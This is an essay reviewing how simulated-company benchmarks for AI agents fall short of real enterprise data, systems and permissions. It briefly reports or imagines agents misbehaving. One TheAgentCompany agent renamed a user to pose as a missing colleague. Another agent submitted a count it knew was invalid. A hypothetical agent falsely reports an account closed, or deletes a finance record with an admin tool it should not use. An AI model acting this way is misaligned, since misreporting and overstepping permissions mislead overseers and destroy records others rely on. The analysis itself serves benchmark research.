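# How far simulated companies fall short of real enterprise complexity

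## What a simulated company is, and what it means for one to fall short

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling software tools. It opens a file, runs a program or sends a message, then uses the result to choose its next action. To find out how much office work agents can do, researchers mostly test them inside simulated companies, which are invented organisations with made-up records, working software and, often, staff played by other language models. The agent gets a job that an employee might get, then a program or a second model checks the result. The scores matter to companies deciding whether to adopt agents, and to economists who study automation.

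Real companies are harder to work in than most simulated ones. They have years of disordered files, old software, unwritten rules, office politics and managers who make vague requests. Scores from simulated companies may therefore be too high, but that conclusion needs more premises than people usually state, and some features of simulations push scores down.

A language model cannot open a file by itself. It needs a scaffold, the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions, so a score always measures the model and scaffold together. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that handle customer records, therefore defines what it tests as a model, the policy that directs its work, and the tools it uses to change company data. Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard* also ranks whole systems because one model can give very different results in different scaffolds.

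### TheAgentCompany

TheAgentCompany is a widely used simulated company, introduced by Xu, Song and colleagues in *The Agent Company* (2024). It represents an imaginary software start-up that makes databases and AI tools. Its internal websites run on four open-source applications that researchers can host on their own machines: GitLab for code and technical documentation, ownCloud for files and office documents, Plane for tracking projects, and RocketChat for messages. The agent also has its own workspace, like a work laptop, with a browser, a code editor and a command line. The researchers filled the applications with data from real software projects and records they prepared by hand, and they can reset everything to the same starting state.

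The agent messages its colleagues on RocketChat. Each colleague is a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original runs) with a profile listing its name, role, responsibilities and projects. Some tasks require the agent to talk to them. For instance, to fill in a section of a US tax form, it has to ask the finance director about two ambiguous questions. How well such characters stand in for people is a separate dispute.

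There are 175 tasks, of which 69 are software engineering, 29 human resources and 28 project management; the rest are mainly administration, data science and finance. Each task has checkpoints worth a set number of points. In one, the agent manages a sprint, a short period of planned development work. It must move unfinished items to the next sprint (2 points), notify the people responsible (1), run a program that measures how much of the code the tests cover (2), upload a summary report (2), and revise the report after comments from a simulated project manager (1). The partial score is

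0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × F,

where F is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earned 4 of the 8 points on the sprint task therefore scored 25%. The headline figure is stricter still and counts only tasks with F = 1. Programs do most of the checking, though in 51 tasks a language model helps to judge the work.

Twenty computer science students, software engineers and project managers spent more than two months and about 3,000 hours on this work, or some 17 hours per task.

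In the 2025 results, the best agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro in the OpenHands scaffold, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit. The scaffold affected performance, as GPT-4o completed 8.6% of the tasks in OpenHands but 4.0% in another scaffold, OWL RolePlay. Some failures had little to do with office work; one agent, for example, could not close a welcome pop-up.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are fairly straightforward, because a program has to be able to grade them, and that none calls for creative work such as thinking up a product. They made the instructions clear enough that a human worker should be able to finish without going back to the person who set the task. They picked occupations with the help of O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs, but wrote the tasks largely from their own experience of such workplaces, and they concede that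 the tasks may differ from what real enterprises ask for. They also warn against concluding from the scores that any whole job is about to disappear.

They also lacked the resources to test human professionals, so nobody knows how far 30% lies below a competent employee's score. A person would probably not score 100%, if only because some of the original graders fail correct answers over small differences in formatting. Inspect Evals' *The Agent Company*, a partial re-implementation in a UK government library of AI tests, notes this grading problem.

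### Where scores stand now

The 30.3% has since been surpassed. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Evolving Agents*, report that their scaffold MUSE, which keeps notes on what worked and consults them later, completed 41.1% of the tasks and scored 51.8% with partial credit. The best earlier agent in their comparison completed 33.1%. MUSE had practised on 18 of the 175 tasks beforehand, but even if it completed all 18, it also completed 54 of the other 157, about 34%. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a light model from 2025, and the team first posted its results that October, in *Learning on the Job* (2025). No one seems to have published a run of a 2026 frontier model on the full set of tasks, so 41% probably understates what current agents would score.

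Scores have risen quickly on WorkBench, a simpler simulated workplace with 690 tasks and five small databases, including an inbox of 500 emails and a calendar of 300 events. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports that the best agent completed 43% of the tasks in March 2024, and that Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% in June 2026. Some of this rise came from Styles and Miller correcting errors in the tasks and stored answers, which raised the old GPT-4's score by eight points without any change to the model. The answers may also have been in newer models' training data, because WorkBench has been public since 2024. Styles and Miller call the result an "optimistic estimate of deployed reliability" because a real inbox holds thousands of old messages and spam.

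### Why researchers invent companies

Few researchers test agents in a working company instead of a simulated one, partly because of confidentiality. For *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) obtained donated records from a real pharmaceutical business, but they had to remove identities and rewrite the material until no record matched a real product, filing or person. Ma, Waters and colleagues (2026) went further in *CompanyBench* and used five years of a financial technology firm's data, with personal details removed: 148 million database rows and millions of messages and work tickets. On 64 hard tasks, the best model, GPT-5.5, passed every required check in 44.4% of attempts. The data remain private, so outsiders cannot inspect what the agents faced. The publisher, Turing, sells data to AI developers, so it has an interest in showing that they need more of it.

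Even these two projects put agents to work on a copy of a company, because agents could damage a live one. In the 2024 WorkBench results, GPT-4 did something harmful, such as emailing the wrong person, in 26% of tasks. The best agent of June 2026 still did so in 1.9%. In TheAgentCompany, one agent couldn't find the colleague it needed, so it gave another user that colleague's name.

Comparing agents fairly also requires repeated trials from an identical start, which a live company cannot provide because it cannot be reset. In *Anchor*, by contrast, Rana and Ivanov (2026) ran 16,159 trials of purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a widely used business management program, with a fresh database for every task.

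Automatic grading also needs an answer key, meaning stored correct answers or end states to compare with the agent's work. A company's files don't provide a reliable one, because they record what its staff did, which may have been wrong and is seldom the only acceptable course. Rana and Ivanov avoided this by writing each task as a mathematical optimisation problem. A solver finds the best achievable result, and the grader accepts any plan that obeys the rules and matches that result. This works for ordering parts at the lowest cost, but it is much harder to see how it would work for replying to an angry customer.

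### Looking realistic and predicting performance

A simulated company can look convincing and still be a poor guide to how agents will perform in a real one. Rana and Ivanov cite τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, where agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks because the grader accepted empty responses. Making the simulated passengers more realistic would not have fixed this. A bare and artificial test, on the other hand, could be a good guide if agents that did well on it also did well at work. Realism is a reason to expect a test to predict performance, but a fairly weak one until somebody has compared the test's scores with performance in real companies.

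Saying that a simulation predicts real performance can mean two things. The level claim is that an agent's simulated score predicts its success rate in a real company, so an agent that scores 60% in the simulation would complete about 60% of comparable real work. The weaker ranking claim is that agents would rank in the same order in a real company as they do in the simulation. The ranking claim is enough for a manager choosing between two products, but deciding whether to hand invoices to an agent at all, or forecasting the effect on jobs, requires the level claim.

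Hua and Lian tested how agents' scores change when they have to work with all of an employee's files. They gave three agents the same eight tasks under two conditions. In one, the agent received a handful of files that an expert had picked for the task, as builders of such tests usually do. In the other, it received everything the relevant employee could see, which was hundreds of files. The agents, instructions and graders stayed the same. The share of grading criteria that the agents met fell from 76.7% with the selected files to 68.0% with the full set, with a 95% interval for the difference of 1.0 to 15.6 points.

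| Agent | Picked files | All visible files | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 79.5% | 6.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 65.3% | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.7% | 59.7% | 7.0 |

The agents ranked in the same order in both conditions, but their scores changed. The gaps between them also changed, with Grok 4.6 losing about half of its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. Two agents swap places only when the leader's score falls further than the other's by more than the original lead, so the claim about rankings is safest for agents that are far apart and least safe for close competitors. On three of the eight tasks, the best agent differed between the conditions. The study is small, and because both conditions are reconstructions, it shows how scores respond as a simulation becomes fuller but does not test either claim against a live company.

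### The inflation argument

A simulated score is inflated if it is higher than the same agent would earn on the real work, and deflated if it is lower. Arguments for inflation usually start from an omission, a feature F that real companies have and simulated ones lack or simplify. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Real companies have F.
2. The simulated company lacks F.
3. F lowers agents' success.
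4. Nothing in a real deployment offsets F.

Therefore, as far as F is concerned, the simulated score is inflated.

The first two premises are usually easy to check. For example, real employees cannot see most of what their company holds, while the staff list of TheAgentCompany assigns the agent the role "All", along with all projects and all message channels. Reading the documentation is enough to establish this difference, but not whether restricted access makes agents fail more often. Restrictions might block an agent from a file it needs, or they might spare it from searching many irrelevant files.

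So the third premise calls for an experiment that changes F and holds everything else fixed. Hua and Lian's experiment does this, but even its results were not uniform. Agents did better with the picked files than with the full set on seven of the eight tasks, and 13 points worse on the eighth.

The fourth premise is the one people most often leave unargued. A company that uses an agent can write better documentation, let the agent ask a person, redesign the job around what the agent does well, or let the agent learn. In MUSE, notes from practice tasks raised the agent's average score on 12 hard new tasks from 23.7% to 33.4%, which hints at how much learning might help. An agent in a real office could gather notes for months, whereas agents in most simulated tests begin each task with no memory of the last. Starting out without knowing a firm's unwritten rules may therefore hurt an agent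 less than a single trial would suggest.

Offsets make success harder to define, though. If a colleague rescues one in five of an agent's tasks, the company gets its work done, but the agent is no better on its own. Anyone comparing a simulated score with a real one first has to decide whether rescued tasks count as successes.

The dispute is about these last two premises. Accepting all four supports a conclusion about only one feature of the simulation. Another feature, such as a grader that rejects good work, may lower the score by as much or more.

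### Measuring the gap

An omission can raise a simulated score in two ways. It can make a given kind of task easier than in real life, or it can change how many tasks of each kind there are. To separate the two, sort the work into kinds. For each kind, let w be its share of all tasks and p the agent's success rate on it, with a subscript for the simulation or the real company. The simulated score S is the sum of w_sim × p_sim over all kinds, and the real success rate R is the sum of w_real × p_real. Adding and subtracting the sum of w_sim × p_real gives

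S − R = Σ w_sim(p_sim − p_real) + Σ (w_sim − w_real)p_real.

The first sum, the environment effect, arises because the same kind of task can be easier or harder in the simulation. The second, the task-mix effect, arises because the simulation contains a different mix of tasks from the real job. Either sum can be negative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only clear tasks and vague ones.

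| Kind of task | Share in simulation | Success in simulation | Share in real job | Success in real job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Vague | 20% | 30% | 60% | 20% |

Then S is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54% and R is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 32%, so the gap is 22 points. The environment effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10 points, since each kind of task is ten points easier in the simulation. The task-mix effect is 0.4 × 50 − 0.4 × 20 = 12 points.

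The two parts need different fixes. Somebody who knew the real task shares could reweight the simulated results without running new tests: 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30 = 42%. That would remove the 12 points due to task mix. The other 10 points would remain until somebody built a harder simulation or measured the agent at work.

The split depends on how one sorts the tasks. If the simulation's vague tasks are only mildly vague and the real ones are very vague, a difference in task mix will be counted as a difference in environment. The split also depends somewhat on the weights. One could just as well weight the environment effect by the real shares, which would generally change the two parts slightly, though it does not in this example.

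Under the formula, a difference between two scores measures the environment effect alone only if the tasks are the same. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the tasks in WorkBench, which uses small invented databases, and 44.4% in CompanyBench, which uses a real firm's records. But the tasks differed too. Ma and colleagues published results for 64 hard tasks, while many of WorkBench's are as simple as booking a meeting. The two totals alone therefore cannot show how much of the fifty-point difference came from the tasks and how much from the environment. Hua and Lian's difference is much smaller, at 8.7 points, but all of it is environment effect because the tasks stayed the same.

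## Data: how much there is, and how disordered it is

Hua and Lian's agents lost 8.7 points when they had to work with everything an employee could see, but the experiment does not show which feature of those files caused the drop. There were far more of them, and some may also have been out of date or contradicted others. People who call real company data "messy" tend to conflate three properties. Volume is how much data there is. Statistical realism is how closely the data match the patterns in real business records, in which a few customers place most of the orders, larger accounts raise more support tickets, and today's balance depends on yesterday's. Disorder is the accumulation of duplicate customers, abandoned tables, and conflicting figures over years of use.

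A company can have a lot of data without much disorder, or the reverse. A bank can hold billions of consistent transactions, while a ten-person firm can keep two price lists that contradict each other. We therefore need separate evidence that leaving each property out of a simulation makes an agent's work easier.

### Volume

A database keeps records in tables. A customer table, for instance, has a row for each customer and a column for each thing the company records about them. Simulated companies differ enormously in how many tables and rows they have, as a comparison in *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) shows. The comparison covers τ-bench, the customer service test mentioned earlier; CRMArena-Pro, which simulates a company's sales and support records; and BIRD, a set of public databases that researchers use to test whether models can turn questions into SQL,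 the standard language for querying databases. The last row below comes from *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system at Google that generates simulated companies to order.

| Test | Tables per database | Rows per database |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 3 | 2,800 |
| BIRD | 7.3 | 549,000 |
| CRMArena-Pro | 25 | 55,000 |
| Argo-Bench | 235 | 7.49 billion |
| SynthCorp (largest company) | about 1,400 | 1.5 million |

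SynthCorp's largest company has six times as many tables as Argo-Bench but one five-thousandth as many rows. The number of tables probably makes an agent's work harder than the number of rows does. With more tables, the agent has to choose which ones to query, and a single business event may be recorded in ten or more. An agent that queries a database never reads most of the rows, and a query that adds up seven billion of them is as short as one that adds up seven thousand. Rows matter more when a model has to read the table directly. In *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (2025), most of the models tested became less accurate as the table grew.

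Argo-Bench is the largest of these tests by rows, and its results appear to be strong evidence that size matters. Tomitsuka and colleagues at the company TextQL simulated a food delivery platform operating in New York City in 2024, with 81 million orders and 3.4 million active customers. They built it from 34 public datasets and reports. Some of these supplied real entities, such as the city's 45,834 restaurants, and others supplied only patterns, such as the lengths of Chicago taxi shifts, which the team used for couriers' shifts. They used published totals as targets. The city requires delivery apps to report their orders, fees and courier pay, and the simulated figures per delivery came within 5% of those reports in 13 of 16 quarterly comparisons. The team then added fraud, such as couriers who steal orders and rings of new accounts that exploit discounts.

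The simulator has complete information about this world, including which couriers steal. The agent sees only what a company would have recorded, laid out in the format of Oracle E-Business Suite, a business management program. It has to work out the facts from these records and act on them by banning accounts, filing forecasts, dividing up a budget or publishing figures for a dashboard. The grader scores each action by its consequences in the simulated world. For example, a list of banned customers earns credit for the fraud it prevents, including fraud that the platform never detected, and loses credit for the revenue that wrongly banned customers would have brought in. The grader compares forecasts with months of data that the agent could not see. A task counts as solved if it scores at least 95 out of 100.

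Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 14 models available in September 2026, solved 34.8% of the 210 tasks and averaged 59.5 points. By then, the top score on Spider 2.0-Snow, an established test in which models write SQL queries over 152 databases, had risen to 96.7% from 23.8% at the test's release.

Spider and Argo-Bench differ at least as much in their tasks as in their data, so the size of Argo-Bench's database can't be assumed to explain this gap. Each Spider question can be answered with one query, while many Argo-Bench tasks require a statistical forecast or an optimal plan, which SQL alone cannot produce. Two thirds of the Spider questions also use public datasets described in tutorials and textbooks, so models may have learned their structure in training.

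Argo-Bench's results also suggest that data volume is not the main explanation. Every task uses the same 235 tables, yet Opus 5.5 averaged 90.0 on finance tasks and 35.3 on forecasts. The same model answered 89% of the questions about SynthCorp's company, which has 1,400 tables. Many of the failures in Argo-Bench came from measuring the wrong thing, which an agent could do in a database of any size. One task was to count the location reports the couriers' app sent each month. The app sends one every half hour while a courier is idle, but the warehouse keeps only the hourly ones, and 46 of 47 completed runs got all twelve monthly counts wrong. GPT-6 Astra flagged the gap, writing that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, but submitted the count anyway.

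Comparisons within a single test can mislead in the same way. In *TACO* (2026), where models must find the relevant tables before writing a query, one model answered over 25% of questions correctly when there were at most 25 relevant tables and under 10% when there were more than 50. But the two groups contained different questions, and those involving more tables may be harder for other reasons.

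*Adaptive-Elbow Graph Traversal for Schema Retrieval in Text-to-SQL* (Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) uses a better experiment, which tests the same BIRD questions on eleven separate databases of 3 to 13 tables each and on a single database that merges all 74 tables. It covers only the search for relevant tables. When two methods found the same number of needed tables in the merged database, the one that decided how many tables to return for each question was about twice as precise as the one that always returned a fixed number. The harm from extra tables therefore depends partly on the agent's search tool.

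*An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (Zhang, Arık and colleagues, 2026) enlarged five BIRD databases from between 6 and 13 tables each to between 108 and 208 by splitting tables, copying them and damaging some of the copies. An agent then had to pick the tables it needed to answer the original questions. Its F1 score, which is lower when it misses necessary tables or picks unnecessary ones, fell only from 95.8% on the original databases to 93.5% on the enlarged ones, and the agent never picked a damaged copy. A simple search engine that returned the ten closest matches scored 30.0% on the enlarged databases.

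This is good evidence that a capable agent can cope with many tables, but the conditions were easy. The catalogue labelled each bad copy as bad, for example as "Dirty STG version", so the agent could reject it without noticing anything wrong with the data. The test also covered only choosing tables, which is one step in a real task.

Training on crowded databases may help too. In *EvoSchema* (2026), adding tables reduced a model's F1 score for picking the right tables from 89.8 to 57.9. When the model's training included altered databases, its score fell only from 90.4 to 89.5. The smaller volume of data in simulated companies does seem to inflate scores, but probably by little for a strong agent with good search tools and an accurate catalogue. The effect may be larger for companies that lack such a catalogue.

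### Statistical realism

A simulated company can be large and still not resemble a real business. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *The Era by Eon Benchmark*. Their generator takes an industry, a company size, a business model, a list of business applications, and a seed (a number that fixes all the random choices). It first creates the workforce, including managers, hiring dates and people who have since left. It then creates customers, followed by sales deals, support tickets, calls and messages that refer to those people. Simulators of 66 real products, including Salesforce and Slack, can then each store the part of this record that the real product would, so a customer in the sales system is the same customer who appears in a support ticket.

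The team scores each company from 0 to 100 on five axes by comparing it with reference targets.

| Axis | What it checks | A sign of artificial data |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The spread of values in each field | Urgent tickets are as common as routine ones |
| Joint | Whether related fields move together | A customer's renewal risk has nothing to do with its open tickets |
| Temporal | Working hours, quarter ends and the order of events | Staff are as busy at 3 a.m. as at noon |
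| Structural | How unevenly activity falls across customers | Every customer has the same number of deals |
| Content | The variety and coherence of the text | A ticket's subject line is about permissions and its body about a scheduled export |

A separate detector reports the share of records with at least one sign that they were artificially generated, such as customers named Dunn, Dunn2 and Dunn3, timestamps that advance in identical steps, or one filler sentence repeated across hundreds of records.

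The original generator averaged 61.8 over 23 companies, and the detector flagged 55.2% of its records. Gruenbaum and colleagues then revised it five times, each time fixing whatever scored worst on their instruments. The average rose to 97.0, and the detector flagged nothing. They also corrected some faulty checks during the revisions, but they rescored the original companies with the final checks, so the gain does not come from easier scoring.

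Even so, a score of 97.0 does not mean that the companies are 97% realistic, because there was no real company to compare them with. The targets come from a mix of Eon's own operational data, published statistics and estimates. If a target is wrong, the generator can score higher by becoming less realistic, and Gruenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that their scorecard cannot detect this. They held back one seed to check that they had not tuned the generator to particular random companies, but this does not guard against tuning it to the checks themselves. The detector is similarly limited to the marks its makers thought of. In a more demanding test, experienced staff would try to tell generated records from those of a company whose data was not used to set the targets.

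The score also doesn't show whether realism affects agents. The team tested nine models, but on only one generated company. Testing the inflation argument would require asking agents the same questions about the old, artificial-looking companies and the improved ones, and nobody appears to have done this.

Zhang, Garg and colleagues doubt that such realism matters much for most database work, because an agent that has to find the right table and apply the right definition does the same work whether or not the amounts in the table follow a realistic curve. Their own data are less uneven than real data. In a simulated bank they modelled on a real Czech one, the busiest fifth of accounts made 29% of transactions, against 37% in the real bank. In their largest retail company, a receipt at the 99th percentile was 2.7 times the typical one, against 10 times in real online orders.

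Their view is plausible for looking up figures, but less so for tasks such as fraud detection that depend on patterns in the data. If honest customers in a simulation never shared a device or an address, any sharing would point to fraud, making the task trivial and inflating scores. Tomitsuka and colleagues therefore had honest users share devices as often as they do in real data.

In other cases the bias could run the other way. For the databases internal to each company, Gruenbaum and colleagues plant near misses, records that meet all but one of a question's conditions. Suppose the question is how many jobs failed in one region and have not since been deleted. In a real database, almost all the failed jobs might be in that region, so an agent that forgot to check the region would still be right or nearly right. With the planted records, the same mistake gives a wrong answer. This is a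 sensible way to test whether agents are careful, but it may make them look worse than they would in a company where such mistakes are often harmless.

The best evidence that realistic patterns can change results comes from models that predict one column of a table from the others. *Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks* (Kim, Schambach and colleagues, 2026) compared such models on 557 prediction tasks from real business records held by the software company SAP and on 260 public tasks. The business data contained more text and codes, more repetition, more lopsided categories and more change over time. On that data, the models that led on the public tasks did worse than an untuned random forest, a much older method. However, the data are private, and Schambach helped develop ConTextTab, one of the models that did well on them. Agents, unlike these models,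 can also clean up a table or look up what a code means before using it. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt the ranking claim when the test data and the real data have different patterns.

### Can a test be disordered and still have exact answers?

Argo-Bench's warehouse is enormous and carefully calibrated, but it has no disorder. No abandoned table overlaps a current one, and all its figures reconcile. Three consultants with 14 to 31 years of experience helped to design it. They found its layout realistic in most respects but said this tidiness was the most significant difference from their customers' systems. Their judgment is informed, but it comes from only three people and does not measure how much disorder a typical company has.

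The tables are also tidier because they have fewer columns, on average 52% as many as their counterparts in Oracle's own demonstration system. The team left out columns that this business would never fill. Tomitsuka and colleagues point out that no task loses information from this, but real data warehouses contain such columns, and an agent has to sort through them. *BenchPress* (2025) describes a data warehouse at Intel in which many fields are partly or entirely empty.

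Tomitsuka and colleagues kept the data clean on purpose. Suppose a company moved from an old orders table to a new one in mid-March, and the two give different totals for that month. An experienced analyst knows that the finance department trusts the new table from the 15th. If nobody has written this down, an agent cannot find it out, and a grader that accepts only the analyst's total penalises the agent for failing to guess. If it is written down, the task mainly tests whether the agent can look it up. The researchers wanted instead to test whether an agent can find its way around an unfamiliar data warehouse.

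*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), which introduces another test of data agents, describes the same difficulty. It explains that live outside data make fair grading difficult because the test's builders cannot keep finding and correcting the errors such data bring in.

But tables can contradict each other without making the answers uncertain, as SynthCorp shows. It creates disorder by simulating the events that cause it. Routine events on a virtual calendar, such as daily sales, fill the tables. Occasionally, a disruptive event changes a table's layout or introduces a new accounting policy, leaving behind traces such as a frozen copy of the old table, blanks in rows older than a new column, or a memo announcing the change. A log hidden from the agent records every operation, so the builders know which table is right. They keep a question only if the files the agent can see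 contain evidence of every change that affects the answer.

The resulting data is quite disordered. In the largest company, redundant copies sat beside the correct tables in 68% of tasks. Across all seven companies, 64% of tasks involved a fact that also appeared in an outdated version. Opus 5.5, working with files and a command line, still matched the stored answer in 88.8% of runs, or 94% ignoring format differences such as giving names instead of ID numbers.

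A log is especially useful when the answer depends on history. One question was how many Bronze members a loyalty scheme had as of August 21. The company reassigned the tiers on August 26 and overwrote the old ones. Opus 5.5 counted the current tiers in all 12 of its runs and got 880, but the correct number was 826. A table with the old tiers was available, and two of the runs found it, but none used it. The first version of the answer key contained the same mistake. The builders caught it only because the log recorded the change, and someone writing an answer key from a real company's final database would not have had that log.

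Yet SynthCorp supports the other half of Tomitsuka and colleagues' argument. Its documents are far more helpful than most office memos. 91% of the facts that an agent needs come with the exact name of the relevant table, column or code, and 93% of the documents contain fragments of SQL. With one attempt at each question and only the layout of the tables, Opus 5.5 got 54.6% right. Adding the document that best matched the question raised this to 71.2%. A test can therefore grade work on disordered data exactly if the conventions are written down somewhere, but it then largely measures how well agents use documentation. It provides little information about companies where the conventions exist only in people's heads.

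Exact grading also changes which questions are kept. When a question has two defensible answers according to SynthCorp's log, the builders add wording to rule one out. Gruenbaum and colleagues write the definitions into each question that spans several systems, and drop a question for any company whose data do not determine the answer. Both choices are fair to the agent, but together they remove the cases in which records conflict and nobody has decided which to believe. In terms of the previous section's formula, this is a task-mix effect, and it probably inflates scores because those cases are hard.

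Builders could put some of these cases back. A good analyst who finds two irreconcilable totals reports both and explains the conflict, and a grader could require an agent to do the same. As a precedent, two of the twelve questions that span systems in Era by Eon require information the company does not have, and the correct response is to say that they cannot be answered.

Clean data may also make it easier for agents to catch their own mistakes. Tomitsuka and colleagues found that successful runs tended to check a definition against a second source. This works well in a warehouse where all the tables agree, because any mismatch must come from the agent's own mistake. In a disordered warehouse, a mismatch might instead mean that one of the tables is wrong.

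### How much disorder costs

The most direct evidence comes from *DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Its 200 tasks were built from real users' sessions on DuMate, an agent product of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The researchers ran five scaffolds, all with the model Claude Opus 4.8, on the original session files. Then they added stale versions, duplicates and files with conflicting or corrupted contents, without changing anything the agent needed for the task. At the highest level of disorder, they made distractors from every file in the workspace, up to ten per task. The scores below combine a checklist (30%) with a language model's judgement of quality (70%).

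| Scaffold | Original files | Most clutter | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuMate | 85.48 | 83.81 | 1.67 |
| Hermes | 81.81 | 61.73 | 20.08 |
| Claude Code | 81.39 | 62.86 | 18.53 |
| OpenCode | 79.82 | 69.37 | 10.45 |
| OpenClaw | 58.21 | 48.72 | 9.49 |

Four of the five lost about ten points or more, so leaving disorder among files out of a test can inflate its scores. The drops also varied enough to reverse the order of Hermes, Claude Code and OpenCode. Two of these three had started less than half a point apart, but OpenCode went from two points behind Hermes to almost eight ahead, which is a problem for the ranking claim. DuMate's small drop suggests that better software can remove most of the difficulty, but Baidu makes DuMate and employs several of the researchers, and the tasks come from DuMate's own users. The clutter is also artificial, and real offices may have more or less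 of it.

In these experiments, a good file was always available. Sometimes, though, the only copy of a record is faulty, and the agent has to decide how to handle it. *RADAR* (2025) creates such cases by using a program to damage clean tables. The program removes values, enters placeholders such as 9999, mixes units, or inserts an absurd outlier such as a resting heart rate of 220. Because the builders start with clean tables, they know the original values.

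Agents seem to have much more trouble with faulty records than with unnecessary ones. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) compares answers to 154 questions when the model receives the original faulty table, the same table with the errors marked, or a repaired table. Marking the errors made little clear difference. Supplying repaired tables instead of marked ones raised accuracy by 39.0 to 59.1 points across three systems, so pointing out an error is often not enough. Labels worked very well for Zhang, Arık and colleagues' agent, but that agent only had to avoid the bad tables, while these systems had to work with them.

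That gain applies to questions about tables with known errors. Many questions at work involve no error that matters, so the size of the gain doesn't measure the effect of disorder in a typical company. Estimating inflation from it would require knowing how often such errors affect real tasks, which nobody seems to have measured.

### When the generator and the agent share assumptions

Tomitsuka and colleagues, drawing on earlier database research, worry that a generator may make the same simplifying assumptions as the systems it is meant to test. Many database programs, for example, estimate how many rows a query will return by treating columns as unrelated. To estimate the share of customers who live in Paris and speak French, such a program multiplies the share who live in Paris by the share who speak French, and on real data the result is far too low. If a generator has also drawn city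 and language independently, the estimate will be about right, and the program will seem more accurate than it would be on real data.

Agents' scores may also be inflated when a language model has generated the company they are tested in. Language models produced the data in τ-bench and CRMArena-Pro, the layout of the internal databases in Era by Eon, and the tables and documents in SynthCorp. A company arranged by one language model may be unusually easy for another to navigate, and it may lack connections that a real business would have. When a language model checked SynthCorp's companies, it found that they broke 12.7% of the links between columns or rows that their designs called for, in some cases because the generator had drawn related columns independently. The effect on scores remains a conjecture. One way to test it would be to compare agents on the same tasks in two versions of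 a company, one laid out by a language model and one copied from a real firm's system.

Argo-Bench avoids part of the problem because no language model generated its records and its standard tables follow Oracle's published design. It still depends on its makers' assumptions. They concede that its membership programme rests on weak evidence, that matching published totals does not guarantee realistic extremes, and that covering one city and one year leaves out foreign currencies and past market shocks. They conclude that the test compares agents and "does not estimate their performance on a real company's warehouse". Even that comparison may not hold in a disordered warehouse if clutter changes the ranking of agents, as it did in DuMateBench.

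## Legacy systems, hidden automation and permissions

Even with clean data, a company can be hard for an agent to work in. An employee may have to use several programs of different ages, each with its own rules about who can do what. Simulated companies usually leave out much of this. Tomitsuka and colleagues, for example, gave their agents one clean data warehouse and one interface for submitting decisions.

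A legacy system is old software that a company still depends on but that is hard to change or connect to. Modern business software usually has an API, a set of commands that other programs use to read and change its records. An old system may not have one, so an agent has to operate its screens as a person would or work from exported files, which may be out of date.

Hidden automation is a set of rules in business software that change other records whenever someone changes one. An agent sees the response to its own action but may not see the other changes it triggered.

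Permissions determine which records each account can access and which actions it can take. Narrow permissions can stop an agent from doing its job, while broad ones can let it expose private data or cause damage. TheAgentCompany leaves permissions out by giving its agent the role "All".

### Closing a supplier account

Suppose a manager tells an agent to close the account of a supplier that the company no longer uses. In a clean simulation, the job takes four steps:

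1. The agent finds the supplier in the purchasing system.
2. It checks that there are no open orders.
3. It changes the supplier's status from "active" to "closed".
4. It tells the manager that the account is closed.

The grader looks up the status, finds "closed" and passes the agent.

An agent in an invented but fairly ordinary company receives the same request. The first two steps go as before. When the agent changes the status, the purchasing system returns "success", which only means that it has accepted the request. An approval rule sets the status to "awaiting approval" and notifies the head of purchasing. If nobody approves the change within five days, another rule resets the status to "active". An agent that trusts the "success" message will report that the account is closed when it isn't. A more careful agent reopens the record, notices the new status and contacts the head of purchasing.

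After approval, the supplier can still receive money. Payments come from a thirty-year-old finance system with its own list of suppliers and no API. It imports a file from the purchasing system every night, but the file lists only new suppliers, so somebody has to open the supplier's screen in the finance system and block payments there. The agent has to find out that this list exists, then work out how to use the screen.

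When the agent reaches the screen, it finds that its account can view the screen but not set the block. It should ask the accounts department to set it. But whoever set up the agent may also have given it an administrator's tool that can delete supplier records. Deleting the supplier's record would stop the payments, but it would also destroy the payment history that auditors need.

| What the agent does | Final status in purchasing | Payments stopped? | Other harm |
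|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the "success" message | Active | No | Manager has a false report |
| Gets approval and asks accounts to set the block | Closed | Yes | None |
| Gets approval and deletes the finance record | Closed | Yes | Payment history lost |

A grader that checks only the purchasing system would give the agent that deleted the record full marks.

### Old systems

The US federal government spends over $100 billion a year on IT, according to *Information Technology* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. About 80% of that goes to operating and maintaining existing systems, according to a podcast about the audit (GAO, 2025). GAO identified 11 of the most critical legacy systems, and for eight of them the responsible agencies had not fully documented a modernisation plan.

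US federal agencies have been slow to modernise their legacy systems. In 2019, GAO examined 65 of these systems and identified the ten most in need of modernisation. It later told Congress that several of the most critical systems used outdated programming languages, ran on unsupported hardware and software, and had known security flaws. By the 2025 audit, agencies had finished modernising three of the ten, according to the trade news site FedScoop. The other seven were 23 to 59 years old.

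These figures show that important organisations run on very old software, but not how often an agent would encounter it. The auditors chose the worst cases, the 80% figure covers newer systems as well as old ones, and a system's age does not determine whether it has an API.

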